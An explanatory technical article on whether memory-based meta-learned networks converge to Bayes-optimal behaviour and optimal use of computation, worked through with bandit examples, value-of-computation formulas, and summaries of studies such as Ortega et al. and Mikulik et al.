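# Do meta-learned policies converge to Bayes-optimal behaviour and to the best use of computation?

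## What do "Bayes-optimal" and "value of computation" mean?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a network on many related problems rather than one, so that it can learn a new problem of the same kind from a few observations. In memory-based meta-learning, the weights stay fixed after training, so the network has to hold whatever it learns about a new problem in memory, such as the activations of a recurrent network or the text that a transformer has already read. A language model adapts in the same way when it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

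An agent is Bayes-optimal if it gets the best expected result possible over a given collection of tasks without knowing in advance which one it faces. An agent uses computation optimally if it runs a calculation exactly when the expected improvement in its final decision outweighs the time and computing resources the calculation uses. Both ideals have exact definitions that predate deep learning. On small problems, a person can work out the optimal behaviour by hand and measure how close a trained network comes to it.

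### Tasks, priors and two loops of learning

A task is a single problem to solve. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, it is usually a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, and rules that fix the probability of the next state and the reward. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot chef. Each kitchen is a different task because its layout is different, with pots in different cupboards. The task distribution is the probability distribution that the training kitchens come from.

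Learning then happens in two loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts quickly to one kitchen over a stretch of interaction that Beck and colleagues call a trial. In memory-based meta-learning, this adaptation happens entirely within the network's memory. In the outer loop, training slowly adjusts the network, using a great deal of data, so that the agent adapts better on average across kitchens.

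Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, translate this set-up into Bayesian statistics. Each possible task is a hypothesis about what the agent is facing. The task distribution is the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence arrives. As observations come in, Bayes' rule reweights the hypotheses in proportion to how well each predicted them, and the new weights are the posterior. To predict the next observation, a Bayesian averages all the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

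If a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, then after s heads and f tails the probability that the next toss comes up heads is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is 1/2 before any toss, 2/3 after one head and 1/3 after one tail. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the two counts are all we need from past tosses to predict future ones.

The training setup determines the prior here, which need not be anyone's opinion, so "Bayes-optimal" is always relative to a task distribution. Ortega and colleagues note that the Bayes-optimal policy is tailored to the distribution it comes from, and an agent that is optimal over one set of kitchens may do badly on another set.

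### A known arm and an unknown one

Suppose an agent can pull either of two slot-machine levers, called arms. The known arm gives a reward of 0.55 on every pull. The unknown arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and its success rate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, like the coin's chance of heads.

With one pull left, the agent should take the known arm, since its expected reward of 0.55 beats the unknown arm's 0.50. With two pulls left, it should try the unknown arm first. Pulling the known arm twice yields 1.10 on average. If the agent starts with the unknown arm, the first pull yields 0.50 on average. Half the time it succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3, and the agent pulls the same arm again for an expected 2/3. The other half of the time it fails, and the agent switches to the known arm for an expected 0.55. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5(2/3 + 0.55) ≈ 1.108.

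| Pulls left | Known arm every time | Unknown arm first, best play after | Known arm's pay at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.108 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.725 | 0.591 |

The first pull of the unknown arm has the lower expected reward in every row. Trying it can still be worthwhile because the result can guide later pulls, and this benefit grows with the number of pulls remaining. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count. *VariBAD* (2019), a paper on training agents to act in this way, describes a Bayes-optimal agent as one that explores only so far as exploring raises its expected return within the horizon. An agent that never tries the unknown arm may be acting optimally or making a mistake, and an observer cannot tell which without knowing the horizon.

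The scoring rule also matters. Beck and colleagues distinguish applications in which every episode of a trial counts from those in which the agent first gets some unscored episodes. If only the second of the two pulls above counted, trying the unknown arm first would give 0.608 against 0.55, a much wider margin than the 1.108 against 1.10 when both count.

### Beliefs as states

The reasoning in the example generalizes by a simple device: treat what the agent believes as part of the situation it is in. For the two arms, the situation consists of the counts s and f and the number n of pulls left. Write μ for the current estimate (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and V for the expected total under best play. Then V with no pulls left is 0, and otherwise

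$$V_n(s,f)=\max\{\,0.55+V_{n-1}(s,f),\;\; \mu\,[1+V_{n-1}(s{+}1,f)]+(1-\mu)\,V_{n-1}(s,f{+}1)\,\}.$$

The first term is for pulling the known arm, which gives no new information, so the counts stay the same. The second is for pulling the unknown arm, which changes the counts whether it succeeds or fails. Working backwards from the last pull gives the table above. Exploration is worthwhile only because more informative counts lead to better later choices, and the equation has no separate bonus for it.

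A Bayes-adaptive decision process is a decision problem whose state includes the agent's beliefs about its task. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits the formulation to Duff (2002) and calls the combined state a hyperstate: the agent's actual position together with its posterior over how the environment works. For the robot, this would be where it stands in the kitchen and how probable it thinks each place for the pots is. Actions affect both parts. Opening a cupboard, for example, moves the arm and shows whether the pots are inside. The optimal policy for this process is the Bayes-optimal policy for the unknown task, and there is an argument that enough training on tasks from the distribution pushes a network with memory towards it.

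Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, applies the same ideal to whole learning algorithms. The Bayes-optimal algorithm is the rule for choosing actions from past experience that earns the highest total reward on average, over both the prior and chance events within the task. If the agent can do exact inference, the prior determines that algorithm.

*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017), an overview of research on such multi-armed bandit problems, traces the exact method for finding the Bayes-optimal policy, backward recursion, to Bellman (1956) and calls it intractable in most cases. Murphy explains that with n unknown arms and h pulls, the number of belief states grows like h²ⁿ, which is on the order of 10⁴⁰ for ten arms and a hundred pulls.

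Some bandit problems have a well-known optimal solution based on the Gittins index. Each arm's index is computed from that arm's state alone, and is the highest discounted average reward obtainable by pulling the arm and stopping at the best time. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) restates the classical result that pulling the arm with the largest index is optimal when the horizon is infinite and discounting is exponential (each later reward shrinks by a constant factor). Both conditions matter. In a two-armed case with a finite horizon, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) finds that the index rule moves to the second arm once a certain parameter of that arm passes about 0.082, whereas the optimal strategy waits until about 0.116. The two strategies still behave almost identically in the paper's simulations,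 so the index remains a good approximation, at least for two arms and short horizons.

Regret is the gap between what an agent earned and what it would have earned had it known the task from the start and followed the best policy. Even a Bayes-optimal agent has regret. In the two-pull example, an agent told the unknown arm's true rate in advance would average 1.3025, while the Bayes-optimal agent averages 1.108. The difference of 0.194 is unavoidable for an agent that isn't told the rate. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on a track of unknown slipperiness, who loses time on the first laps finding out how the car drives and brakes. Comparing a trained agent with one that already knows the task is therefore too harsh a test of Bayes-optimality.

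Some researchers would replace the Bayesian ideal with the policy that has the smallest worst-case regret. As Murphy points out, a prior lets an agent adapt quickly and plan far ahead, but somebody has to supply it, and a policy built for the worst case copes better with changes that nobody modelled. Ortega and colleagues add that an agent trained to maximize an average ignores how widely its results vary, which can make it brittle when the training tasks misrepresent the world. The Bayesian ideal is still the natural standard for judging whether training reaches its own target, because the outer loop optimizes an average over the task distribution.

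### From pulls to simulations

In a variant of the example, the agent has only one real pull. Before it, the agent may run a mental simulation of the unknown arm, which succeeds at the arm's true success rate but gives no reward. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studies this problem, with one arm of known value and one with a uniform prior on its success rate, as a model of a program deciding how long to think.

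Without the simulation, the agent takes the known arm and expects a reward of 0.55. If the agent runs the simulation, half the time it succeeds and the agent picks the unknown arm, whose expected reward is now 2/3. If the simulation fails, the agent keeps the known arm. The expected reward with the simulation is 0.5(2/3) + 0.5(0.55) = 0.608, a gain of 0.058. The simulation is worth running only if doing so reduces the reward by less than 0.058.

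In the two-pull problem, one look at the unknown arm also improved the following choice by 0.058. The agent gave up 0.05 in expected reward to get that look, because the first pull was worth 0.50 instead of 0.55, so the net gain was 0.008 (1.108 versus 1.10). The reward given up in a real pull depends on the arm. A simulation instead uses processor time or time before a deadline, and the amount it uses is usually unrelated to how good the simulated action is.

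The value of computation puts this in general terms. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, attribute the definition to Russell and Wefald, whose work around 1990 turned it into a theory of search control. It is the expected improvement in the final decision from running a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. With b for the present belief, b′ for the belief after computation c, U(b) for the expected value of the best action on present beliefs, and V(b′) for the value of going on optimally from b′,

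$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}[V(b')]-\mathrm{cost}(c)-U(b).$$

The agent should stop and act when no available computation has a positive value.

The phrase "continuing in the best way" matters when the agent may want to run more than one simulation. At a price of 0.02 per simulation, the agent in the example should run one simulation and then choose, whatever the outcome. The value of that computation is 0.058 − 0.02, or 0.038. At a price of 0.01, a second simulation is worthwhile after a success, because a failure would bring the estimate back to 0.5 and make the known arm the better choice again. After a first failure the agent should stop, since even a success would only bring the unknown arm back to 0.5. The option to continue adds about 0.007 to the value of the first simulation, which becomes 0.058 + 0.007 − 0.01, or 0.055. Many practical methods ignore this option and score each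 computation as though it were the last. This myopic shortcut can make an agent stop too soon.

The problem of choosing what to compute and when to stop can itself be written as a decision process, called the metalevel decision process. Its states are the agent's beliefs, and its actions are the available computations and stopping. Each computation changes the belief and gives a negative reward, while stopping gives a reward equal to the expected value of the best real action under current beliefs. "Metalevel" distinguishes this process from the object level, where the agent acts on the world. Hay and colleagues trace the idea to Matheson and I. J. Good, who both proposed in 1968 that a program could choose its calculations by their expected benefit. Good later used "Type II rationality" to describe an agent that solves the metalevel problem optimally before acting.

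Hay and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent's expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. In the example, knowing the unknown arm's rate exactly would raise the expected value of the choice from 0.55 to 0.651, so with a penalty of 0.01 an optimal agent runs at most about ten simulations on average. For this problem they also prove a limit on the number of simulations in any single run, which is about 22 at that penalty.

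No such ceiling exists in general. Suppose the known arm succeeds with probability 1/2 and the unknown arm's success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. One success and one failure then cancel exactly, returning the agent to its initial beliefs. If each simulation reduces the agent's reward by a small enough amount, the agent should keep simulating whenever it returns to those beliefs. With bad luck, the optimal agent can therefore lose more reward to simulations than the decision is worth. Long deliberation on an easy-looking problem doesn't prove that a policy is bad, because a policy should be judged by its average result over many problems.

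Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, shows that a computation that yields more information can be worth arbitrarily less than one that yields less. In his example, an agent guesses two hidden bits and incurs a loss for each wrong guess. The first bit is a fair coin toss, and a wrong guess about it causes a very small loss. The second is 1 with a small probability q, and a wrong guess about it causes a large loss. Looking up the first bit yields more information, but looking up the second is worth more. If the loss for the first bit is a hundredth of the loss for the second and q is 0.1, looking up the first bit is worth a twentieth as much as looking up the second. Tuisov proves a bound in one direction only. When losses are bounded and depend only on the quantity the agent is learning about, a computation that yields little information cannot be worth much as a single step.

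### How the two ideals differ

The usual definition of Bayes-optimality doesn't count the computation needed to choose an action. With ten arms, the Bayes-optimal agent picks the best pull, however much computation it takes to work through all those belief states. A slow agent and a fast one that pull the same arms therefore score the same. The metalevel ideal also counts computation, so two agents that make identical final choices can score differently.

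The mathematics is nevertheless the same in both cases. Tuisov defines the state of the metalevel problem as the record of past computations, and takes the probability of each result from the posterior, as a Bayesian would for observations of the world. Stopping means making the Bayes-optimal final decision on the evidence so far. So the best policy for using computation is a Bayes-optimal policy for a problem in which computations supply the observations and each one carries a penalty. Any argument that training brings a network to Bayes-optimal behaviour should also apply to a network that chooses its own computations, provided that the training reward includes that penalty.

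Methods for one problem still do not transfer freely to the other. Tuisov's framework covers only procedures whose inner steps matter through the final output, which excludes bandits where the reward from every pull counts. Hay and colleagues criticise UCT, a widely used method for searching game trees, for choosing its simulations with a rule designed for real pulls. The rule avoids options that look poor, although a simulated loss does no extra harm, and it has no criterion for stopping. The Gittins result also fails for choosing simulations. In a case with two uncertain actions and a third of known value, Hay and colleagues show that changing the known value reverses which uncertain action the agent should examine first, a reversal that no index computed separately for each action could produce.

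The metalevel ideal also accounts for the resources each computation uses but not for those used in choosing among computations, which can be the harder problem. Tuisov remarks that solving the metalevel equations is generally as difficult as solving the original search problem, and Callaway and colleagues call the exact value of computation intractable. An agent that calculated this value before every step would use far more computation deciding what to think about than thinking. Russell and Wefald had already suggested learning an approximation, so that this work is done once, during training. The result is a learned metareasoner, a trained policy that chooses which computations to run and when to stop.

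## Why should training on many tasks produce a Bayes-optimal learner?

The training objective gives a reason to expect Bayesian behaviour from a recurrent network or transformer, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it. If a network achieves the lowest possible average loss over a distribution of tasks, without being told which task it faces, its outputs must match those of a Bayesian whose prior is that distribution. Ortega and colleagues made this argument in a 2019 report, first for prediction and then for action. This mathematical result is about the best possible network, so how well it applies to a real one depends on how training goes.

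### The best predictor is a mixture

Take prediction first. A task θ is a source of sequences, such as a coin with a certain chance of heads. P(θ) is the probability of that task under the task distribution, and P(τ|θ) is the probability that the task generates the sequence τ. The network assigns its own probability π(τ) to each sequence, and a loss ℓ(π; τ) scores it on the sequence that came up. The expected loss averages over tasks and over the sequences that each task generates:

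$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid\theta)\,\ell(\pi;\tau).$$

The usual score for prediction is log loss, −log π(τ), which is small when the network gave a high probability to what happened. Log loss depends on the sequence and not on the task behind it, so we can do the sum over tasks first:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=-\sum_{\tau}P(\tau)\log\pi(\tau),\qquad P(\tau)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

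The mixture distribution P(τ) is the probability of τ given the task distribution but not the task. The expected loss is the cross-entropy of π from this mixture, which is the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the mixture, which does not depend on π. The second measures how far π is from the mixture and is zero only when the two are equal. The expected loss is therefore lowest when π(τ) = P(τ).

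With two tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is uniform between 0 and 1, the mixture gives probability 1/3 to two heads, 1/3 to two tails and 1/6 to each mixed order. A network with the lowest loss must assign exactly these probabilities. Its prediction after one head then follows by division: (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, as the Bayesian rule for coins requires. In general, if x₍<t₎ stands for everything before step t, the best prediction is

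$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

The right-hand side is the posterior average of the hypotheses' predictions, so the mixture's predictions adapt as the sequence unfolds.

Ortega and colleagues also restate a classical bound on the extra loss from not knowing the task. Over a whole sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true task θ* by at most −log P(θ*). With 1,024 equally likely tasks, the excess is at most 10 bits, whether the sequence has 20 steps or 20,000.

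### Why ordinary samples are enough

Nobody can compute these sums for a rich collection of tasks, so training uses sampling instead. The program draws a task at random, generates a sequence from it, gives the network only the sequence, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It never calculates a posterior, but among the samples that begin with a given sequence, each task appears in proportion to its posterior probability. This is why Ortega and colleagues describe the training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule.

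Suppose the program draws 600 coins and tosses each one twice. About 300 sequences start with heads. The coins behind them are no longer a uniform sample, because a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads is nine times as likely to be among them as a coin with a 0.1 chance, so about 200 of the 300 sequences continue with heads. Selecting the sequences that start with heads reweights the coins as Bayes' rule prescribes, and the network only has to fit the resulting frequency, 2/3.

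This turns an inference problem into a curve-fitting problem. The computationally intensive part happens once, during training, and afterwards each new case takes a single pass through the network. This is called amortization.

This works only if the task is hidden from the network. If the input revealed which coin the program had drawn, or if the memory still held information from an earlier sequence with the same coin, the network could use it to lower its loss, and would become the best predictor for a different problem. Ortega and colleagues therefore reset the memory to the same starting state for every sequence.

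They also point out that meta-learning can happen even when nobody has designed a task distribution. If a network with finitely many memory states reads one endless stream, at least one of those states must recur infinitely often. Each return to it starts a new stretch of the stream, and the process generating the stream may be in a different condition each time. These stretches act like sequences from different tasks. Training on the stream then adapts the network to an accidental task distribution, and its developers cannot easily control what it learns.

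### What the memory has to hold

At each step, a recurrent network takes the latest observation and its previous memory and outputs a prediction and a new memory. The memory is its only record of earlier observations, so to match the Bayesian prediction at every step, the memory must contain a sufficient statistic, a summary that predicts the future as well as the full history would. For the coin, the counts of heads and tails are such a summary. Twenty tosses can produce over a million different sequences but only 21 different pairs of counts.

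A network that tracks the counts of heads and tails behaves like a state machine, in which each memory state is a node and each observation is an arrow to the next node. In the smallest such machine, heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same node. The objective does not favour the smallest machine, though, because duplicate states do not raise the loss as long as their predictions agree. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with exact Bayesian agents and suspect that their networks keep separate states for different orders of the same observations, which a Bayesian agent would merge.

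The coin task is easy because the order of the flips doesn't matter. When order matters, the network has to distinguish more histories, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

### From predicting to acting

When the network chooses actions, its choices affect what it observes, and the score is reward. The objective becomes the average total reward over an episode of T steps:

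$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\;\Big|\;\theta,\pi\Big].$$

The agent picks each action without seeing θ, so the action adds no information about the task to what the history already contains, and the filtering argument applies again. Across all training episodes in which the agent reaches history h and takes action a, the next observation is o with probability Σ_θ P(θ|h) P(o|θ, h, a). Training on many tasks is therefore equivalent to training in a single environment whose state is the history and whose transition probabilities are these posterior predictions. This environment is the Bayes-adaptive decision process, and its best policy is the Bayes-optimal one.

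In the two-arm example with two pulls, the best policy averages 1.108 because it tries the unknown arm first and uses the result to choose the second pull. Training can find that policy only if it credits the first pull with reward from the second.

Ortega and colleagues do this by training the network to estimate the total future reward for each possible action. The agent starts out choosing almost at random and gradually shifts towards the action with the highest estimate. The slow shift gives the network time to learn the value of less promising branches before the agent stops exploring them. This is harder than prediction because the policy that generates the data is still changing.

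### Imitating the best action gives posterior sampling

In simulated training tasks, the designer knows θ and can often compute the best action, so the network could learn by supervised learning with that action as the label. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) describes a general framework of this kind, in which one algorithm generates the histories and an expert algorithm supplies the actions to imitate. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the optimal policy for the sampled task as the expert. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives the current state and a set of past interactions with the task, and learns to predict the best action in that state.

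By the cross-entropy argument, the ideal network, which does not observe θ, minimizes its loss by giving each action the posterior probability that this action is the best one. An agent that draws its actions from these probabilities is doing posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, in which it picks a hypothesis in proportion to its probability and acts as though that hypothesis were true. Ortega and colleagues derived this result in 2019. Lee and colleagues prove a matching theorem for their transformer, assuming it fits its training distribution exactly.

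Posterior sampling is different from Bayes-optimal behaviour. In the two-arm example, the unknown arm is better than the known one with probability 0.45, so the imitator pulls it 45% of the time. It does this whether there is one pull left, when trying the arm is a waste, or a thousand, when trying it is clearly right. Over two pulls it averages about 1.074, less than the 1.10 from never exploring. The labels identify the better arm but not the value of information, so the number of remaining pulls doesn't affect the choice.

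The loss matters less over long runs. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a class of finite decision problems, total regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. In their experiments on five-armed bandits over 500 steps, the transformer matched both Thompson sampling and UCB, a standard rule that favours arms with uncertain payoffs.

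The transformer can also outperform the algorithm that produced its training histories. When rewards in all the tasks depended linearly on a few hidden features, the transformer learned to use that structure from the task distribution, even though the histories came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the structure.

In problems with several steps, a robot chef that draws a new hypothesis at every step may walk halfway to one cupboard and then turn towards another. Ortega and colleagues suggest updating the posterior only after longer stretches, such as an episode. In their proof, Lee and colleagues add the episode's earlier states and actions to the network's input, which makes later actions consistent with the hypothesis behind the earlier ones. Their experiments omit this history, so they only approximate posterior sampling in multi-step problems.

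The loss and the way the agent chooses an action from the network's output also matter. If the agent always takes the most probable action instead of sampling, it pulls the known arm, learns nothing from it and so keeps pulling it forever. With numerical actions, squared-error loss makes the ideal network output the posterior mean of the best action, which can be worse.

Suppose a shop faces one of two equally likely demand curves, 28 − 7p or 18 − 3p units at price p. The best prices are 2 and 3 respectively, so the network picks their average, 2.5. Both curves give sales of 10.5 units at that price, so if the random variation is also the same, the sales never help the network tell the curves apart. The price stays at 2.5 permanently, although a single day at another price could have helped identify the curve.

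Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, study pricing, inventory and bandit problems of this type. They describe the trained transformer as a nearly Bayes-optimal predictor of the best action, and use this to explain why it may explore too little. An agent that is nearly optimal at this prediction can still be far from Bayes-optimal in the sense used here, which is earning the highest expected reward.

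### When an agent's own actions look like evidence

Imitation also creates a problem if the expert chose the actions in the histories as well as the labels. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model of the expert's behaviour correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model itself chooses, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is 1/2.

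The model has treated its own guess as if it came from someone who knew the answer. To correct this, the agent's own actions should be treated as interventions, so that the Bayesian update uses the observed results and ignores the probability that an informed expert would have taken the action. The simplest way to do this in training is to generate the actions in the histories without access to θ and use the expert only for the labels.

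Lee and colleagues call such histories compliant. They prove that any two compliant ways of generating histories lead to the same ideal network, as long as both can produce the same histories. *OMGPT* (2025), which applies a transformer to operational decisions such as pricing, similarly shows that the decision function that minimizes the expected training loss is the same whichever function generated the histories.

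Generating training histories by pulling arms at random is therefore possible in theory, but Wang and colleagues explain why it goes wrong in practice. Once deployed, the transformer produces its own histories, which may be very different from the random ones, and its predictions are reliable only on inputs similar to those it trained on. In an earlier regret bound, the penalty for this mismatch includes a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

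Their solution is to start with histories from a fixed rule and later mix in histories that the current transformer generates. In their experiments, about two thirds of the data in the later phase come from the transformer. Theory and practice differ here because the theorem applies to a network that is exactly right everywhere, while a real network is more accurate where it has more training data.

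### What the argument takes for granted

The network needs enough capacity and memory to represent the Bayes-optimal policy. Otherwise, it can at best be optimal given what it can remember. After ten heads in a row, a coin predictor that remembers only the last toss would give heads a probability of 2/3, while a full Bayesian predictor would give 11/12. Mikulik and colleagues warn that strong regularization, which penalizes complex networks, can also reduce capacity, and that nobody knows how to measure a network's effective capacity precisely.

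The argument also requires an unlimited supply of tasks. If a network trains on only a hundred coins, those coins are its prior, and a large network may predict them well but do badly on a new coin. The horizon in training must also match the horizon in use. An agent trained on single pulls learns to take the known arm, and will keep doing so when it gets two pulls, even if trying the unknown arm first would be better. Longer runs may also put its memory into states that never occurred in training.

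The training signal must cover the full return. If it credits each pull only with its immediate reward, the best policy under that signal is to take the known arm every time. Wiping the agent's memory between episodes of the same trial has a similar effect, because nothing the agent learns in one episode can help in the next.

Finally, training shapes the network's behaviour only on histories that occur during training. An agent that never pulls the unknown arm gets no practice responding to its results. Average training reward doesn't reveal the problem, which appears only when something forces the agent into an unfamiliar history.

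### Does training reach the optimum?

People often treat three different claims as one. The first is that the Bayes-optimal policy is the best policy under the training objective. The second is that training would not change a network that was already Bayes-optimal. The third is that training a network from random initial weights makes it Bayes-optimal.

As proved above, the Bayes-optimal policy is best if the conditions hold. It is then also a fixed point of learning, because no small change to the weights improves the objective at an optimum. Noise in the training samples will still move the weights a little. But a poor policy can also be a fixed point, so we can't infer much from this property alone about where training ends up.

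The two arms show how. Let q be the probability that the agent tries the unknown arm first, and r the probability that it stays with that arm after a success. If it handles every other situation correctly, its expected total is approximately

$$J = 1.10 + q\,(0.058\,r - 0.05).$$

When r is below about 0.86, exploring lowers the total, so training reduces q. The gradient that raises r is proportional to q, so it shrinks as the agent explores less. Suppose training follows the gradient directly on these two probabilities, and r starts at 0.5. If q starts above about 0.36, the agent reaches the optimum of 1.108. If q starts lower, the agent stops exploring before it has learned to use the results, and its total settles at 1.10. The dynamics in real networks are more complicated, but exploring and learning to use the results still each help only when the agent also does the other. The gradual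 shift from random to greedy choice that Ortega and colleagues use is one way around this.

No general theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches the Bayes-optimal policy. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimizer. Lee and colleagues justify their similar assumption by showing that the global minimizer approaches the right answer as the training data grow, but this leaves open whether training finds that minimizer.

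Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions and found that runs from different initial weights converged to nearly Bayes-optimal behaviour. They present this as confirmation that the optimum is a fixed point. It also supports the stronger claim that training reaches the optimum, at least on tasks of this size. They add that the result depends on the network being able to represent the optimal policy and on training converging, and that either condition may fail in more complex cases.

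### Other objectives produce other agents

If the objective determines the agent, changing the objective should change the agent predictably. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) tested this with attitudes to uncertainty in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*. A Bayes-optimal agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers only the average reward. It is also neutral towards ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

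To train a risk-averse agent, they make the environment respond to the agent's own estimates of value. If T(o|a) is the normal probability of outcome o after action a, and V̂(o) is the value the agent currently assigns to that outcome, the training environment instead uses probabilities proportional to

$$T(o\mid a)\,e^{\beta\hat V(o)}.$$

A negative β makes high-value outcomes less likely in training than they really are. For small β, the value the agent learns for an action is roughly the mean plus β times the variance. Take an urn with five green marbles worth +1 and five red ones worth −1, whose true average is 0. With β = −1, training draws a green marble only 12% of the time, and the urn appears to be worth −0.76, so the agent learns to prefer an urn of white marbles that always pay 0.

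In experiments by Grau-Moya and colleagues, agents trained with β = −1 chose the safe urn most of the time. Higher values of β made agents more willing to gamble, especially on urns with widely varying rewards. At β = 0, where theory predicts a risk-neutral agent, the agents were nearly, but not exactly, neutral. The researchers guess that noisy gradients or reinforcement learning's tendency to overestimate values may be responsible.

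To respond to ambiguity, an agent must be able to detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Researchers trained an ensemble of 20 agents on urns with white, red and green marbles. The agents agreed about these colours but disagreed about a colour they had never seen. The researchers then trained another policy, which saw only the ensemble's value estimates, on urns that also contained blue marbles. At test time they introduced yellow marbles, which neither the ensemble nor the policy had seen. The policy avoided yellow marbles if blue ones had given low rewards in training, and sought them out if blue ones had given high rewards. The same pattern appeared in a small grid world.

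The additional policy still maximizes average reward. It is cautious because unfamiliar things turned out badly in training, so its caution will carry over only to unfamiliar things that make the ensemble disagree in a similar way.

None of these objectives penalizes computation, which matters only as a limit on what the network can represent. To train a network to use computation sparingly, the designer has to let it control how much it computes and subtract a penalty for that computation from its reward.

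Even then, training can get stuck, as it does with exploration. For example, the agent with one real pull can first run a mental simulation of the unknown arm for a penalty of 0.02. The simulation is worth running only if the agent chooses the unknown arm at least 34% of the time after a simulated success. Below that rate, training discourages the agent from simulating, and it may stop before it has learned how to use the simulations.

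## How closely do trained networks predict like an exact Bayesian?

On small problems where the exact posterior can be calculated, trained networks' predictions are often very close to the exact Bayesian ones. How close depends on the network's type and size and on the kind of inference the task requires. Even a close match doesn't show that the network represents the correct posterior, because different posteriors can lead to the same prediction.

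Most of these comparisons measure log loss in bits, using base-2 logarithms. If the exact probability of heads is 2/3 and a network predicts 0.61, its expected extra loss is about 0.01 bits per toss.

### Fourteen tasks with known answers

Mikulik and colleagues used 14 tasks, of which ten are prediction problems and four are bandits. Three of the prediction problems involve coins, three involve a source with three possible outcomes, and four involve numbers from exponential or normal distributions. Problems of the same type mostly differ in their prior. One coin task draws the chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, while another favours coins that rarely land heads. The bandits all have two arms. Some pay 0 or 1, and others pay a normally distributed reward. Each episode lasts 20 steps and uses a newly drawn instance of the task.

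The networks are LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network with learned gates that control what stays in memory. Their layers have 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits, which gives memories of 64 and 512 numbers. The prediction networks trained for ten million steps to minimise log loss, and the bandit networks trained for a hundred million steps to maximise reward.

To compare predictions, Mikulik and colleagues gave the same 500 episodes to the network and to the exact Bayesian and computed

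$$d=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{k=1}^{500}\sum_{t=1}^{20}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi^{\mathrm{Opt}}_{t}\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{RNN}}_{t}\right).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is the expected extra log loss from using the network's probabilities, π^RNN, instead of the Bayesian's, π^Opt. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree at every step of every episode.

This measure doesn't work for bandits, because when two arms are equally good, either choice is optimal. For these tasks the distance is the absolute difference in average total reward. This test is more forgiving, because two rather different policies can earn almost the same reward. In the two-pull example, an agent that never explores earns only 0.008 less than the Bayes-optimal agent. The reference agent follows the Gittins index rule, which is probably very close to the best policy for 20 pulls but may not match it exactly.

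By these measures, the trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the Bayesian agent, and they stayed close to it when the episodes ran to 30 steps. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each task. These behaved differently early in training, then approached the Bayesian solution along similar paths, learning some parts of the episode before others.

Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks without recurrent memory, which received only a window of recent steps as input. These networks performed much worse when the window was short. Extending it to the whole episode almost closed the gap on some tasks, including those with three outcomes, but on others performance levelled off below that of the LSTM.

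### Does the memory work like a Bayesian's?

Mikulik and colleagues also used simulation, an idea from computer science, to check whether the LSTM's memory holds the sufficient statistic that the theory requires. Machine A simulates machine B if every state of B has a counterpart in A that gives the same outputs, and the counterparts follow one another in the same way as B's states do.

A network's memory is a list of real numbers, so it cannot be expected to match the exact Bayesian's state perfectly. Mikulik and colleagues reduced the memory to the two to four directions in which it varies most, matching the number of quantities the Bayesian tracks. They then trained a small network to convert one machine's states into the other's. In the coin task, this network estimates the Bayesian's counts from the LSTM's memory.

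The researchers score the translation in two ways. The state score is the squared error of the estimated counts. The output score measures how far the LSTM's prediction is from the one the Bayesian formula gives for those counts. They then test the reverse translation by converting the Bayesian's counts into a memory state and running the LSTM's output layer on it.

Translating from the LSTM to the Bayesian worked well on both scores, but translating in the other direction sometimes gave a poor output score. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the LSTM keeps separate states for different orders of the same observations, since a translator cannot turn the Bayesian's single state into several. The procedure may also contribute, because it sets the remaining directions of the memory to their average values, which may produce memory states that never occur in normal use.

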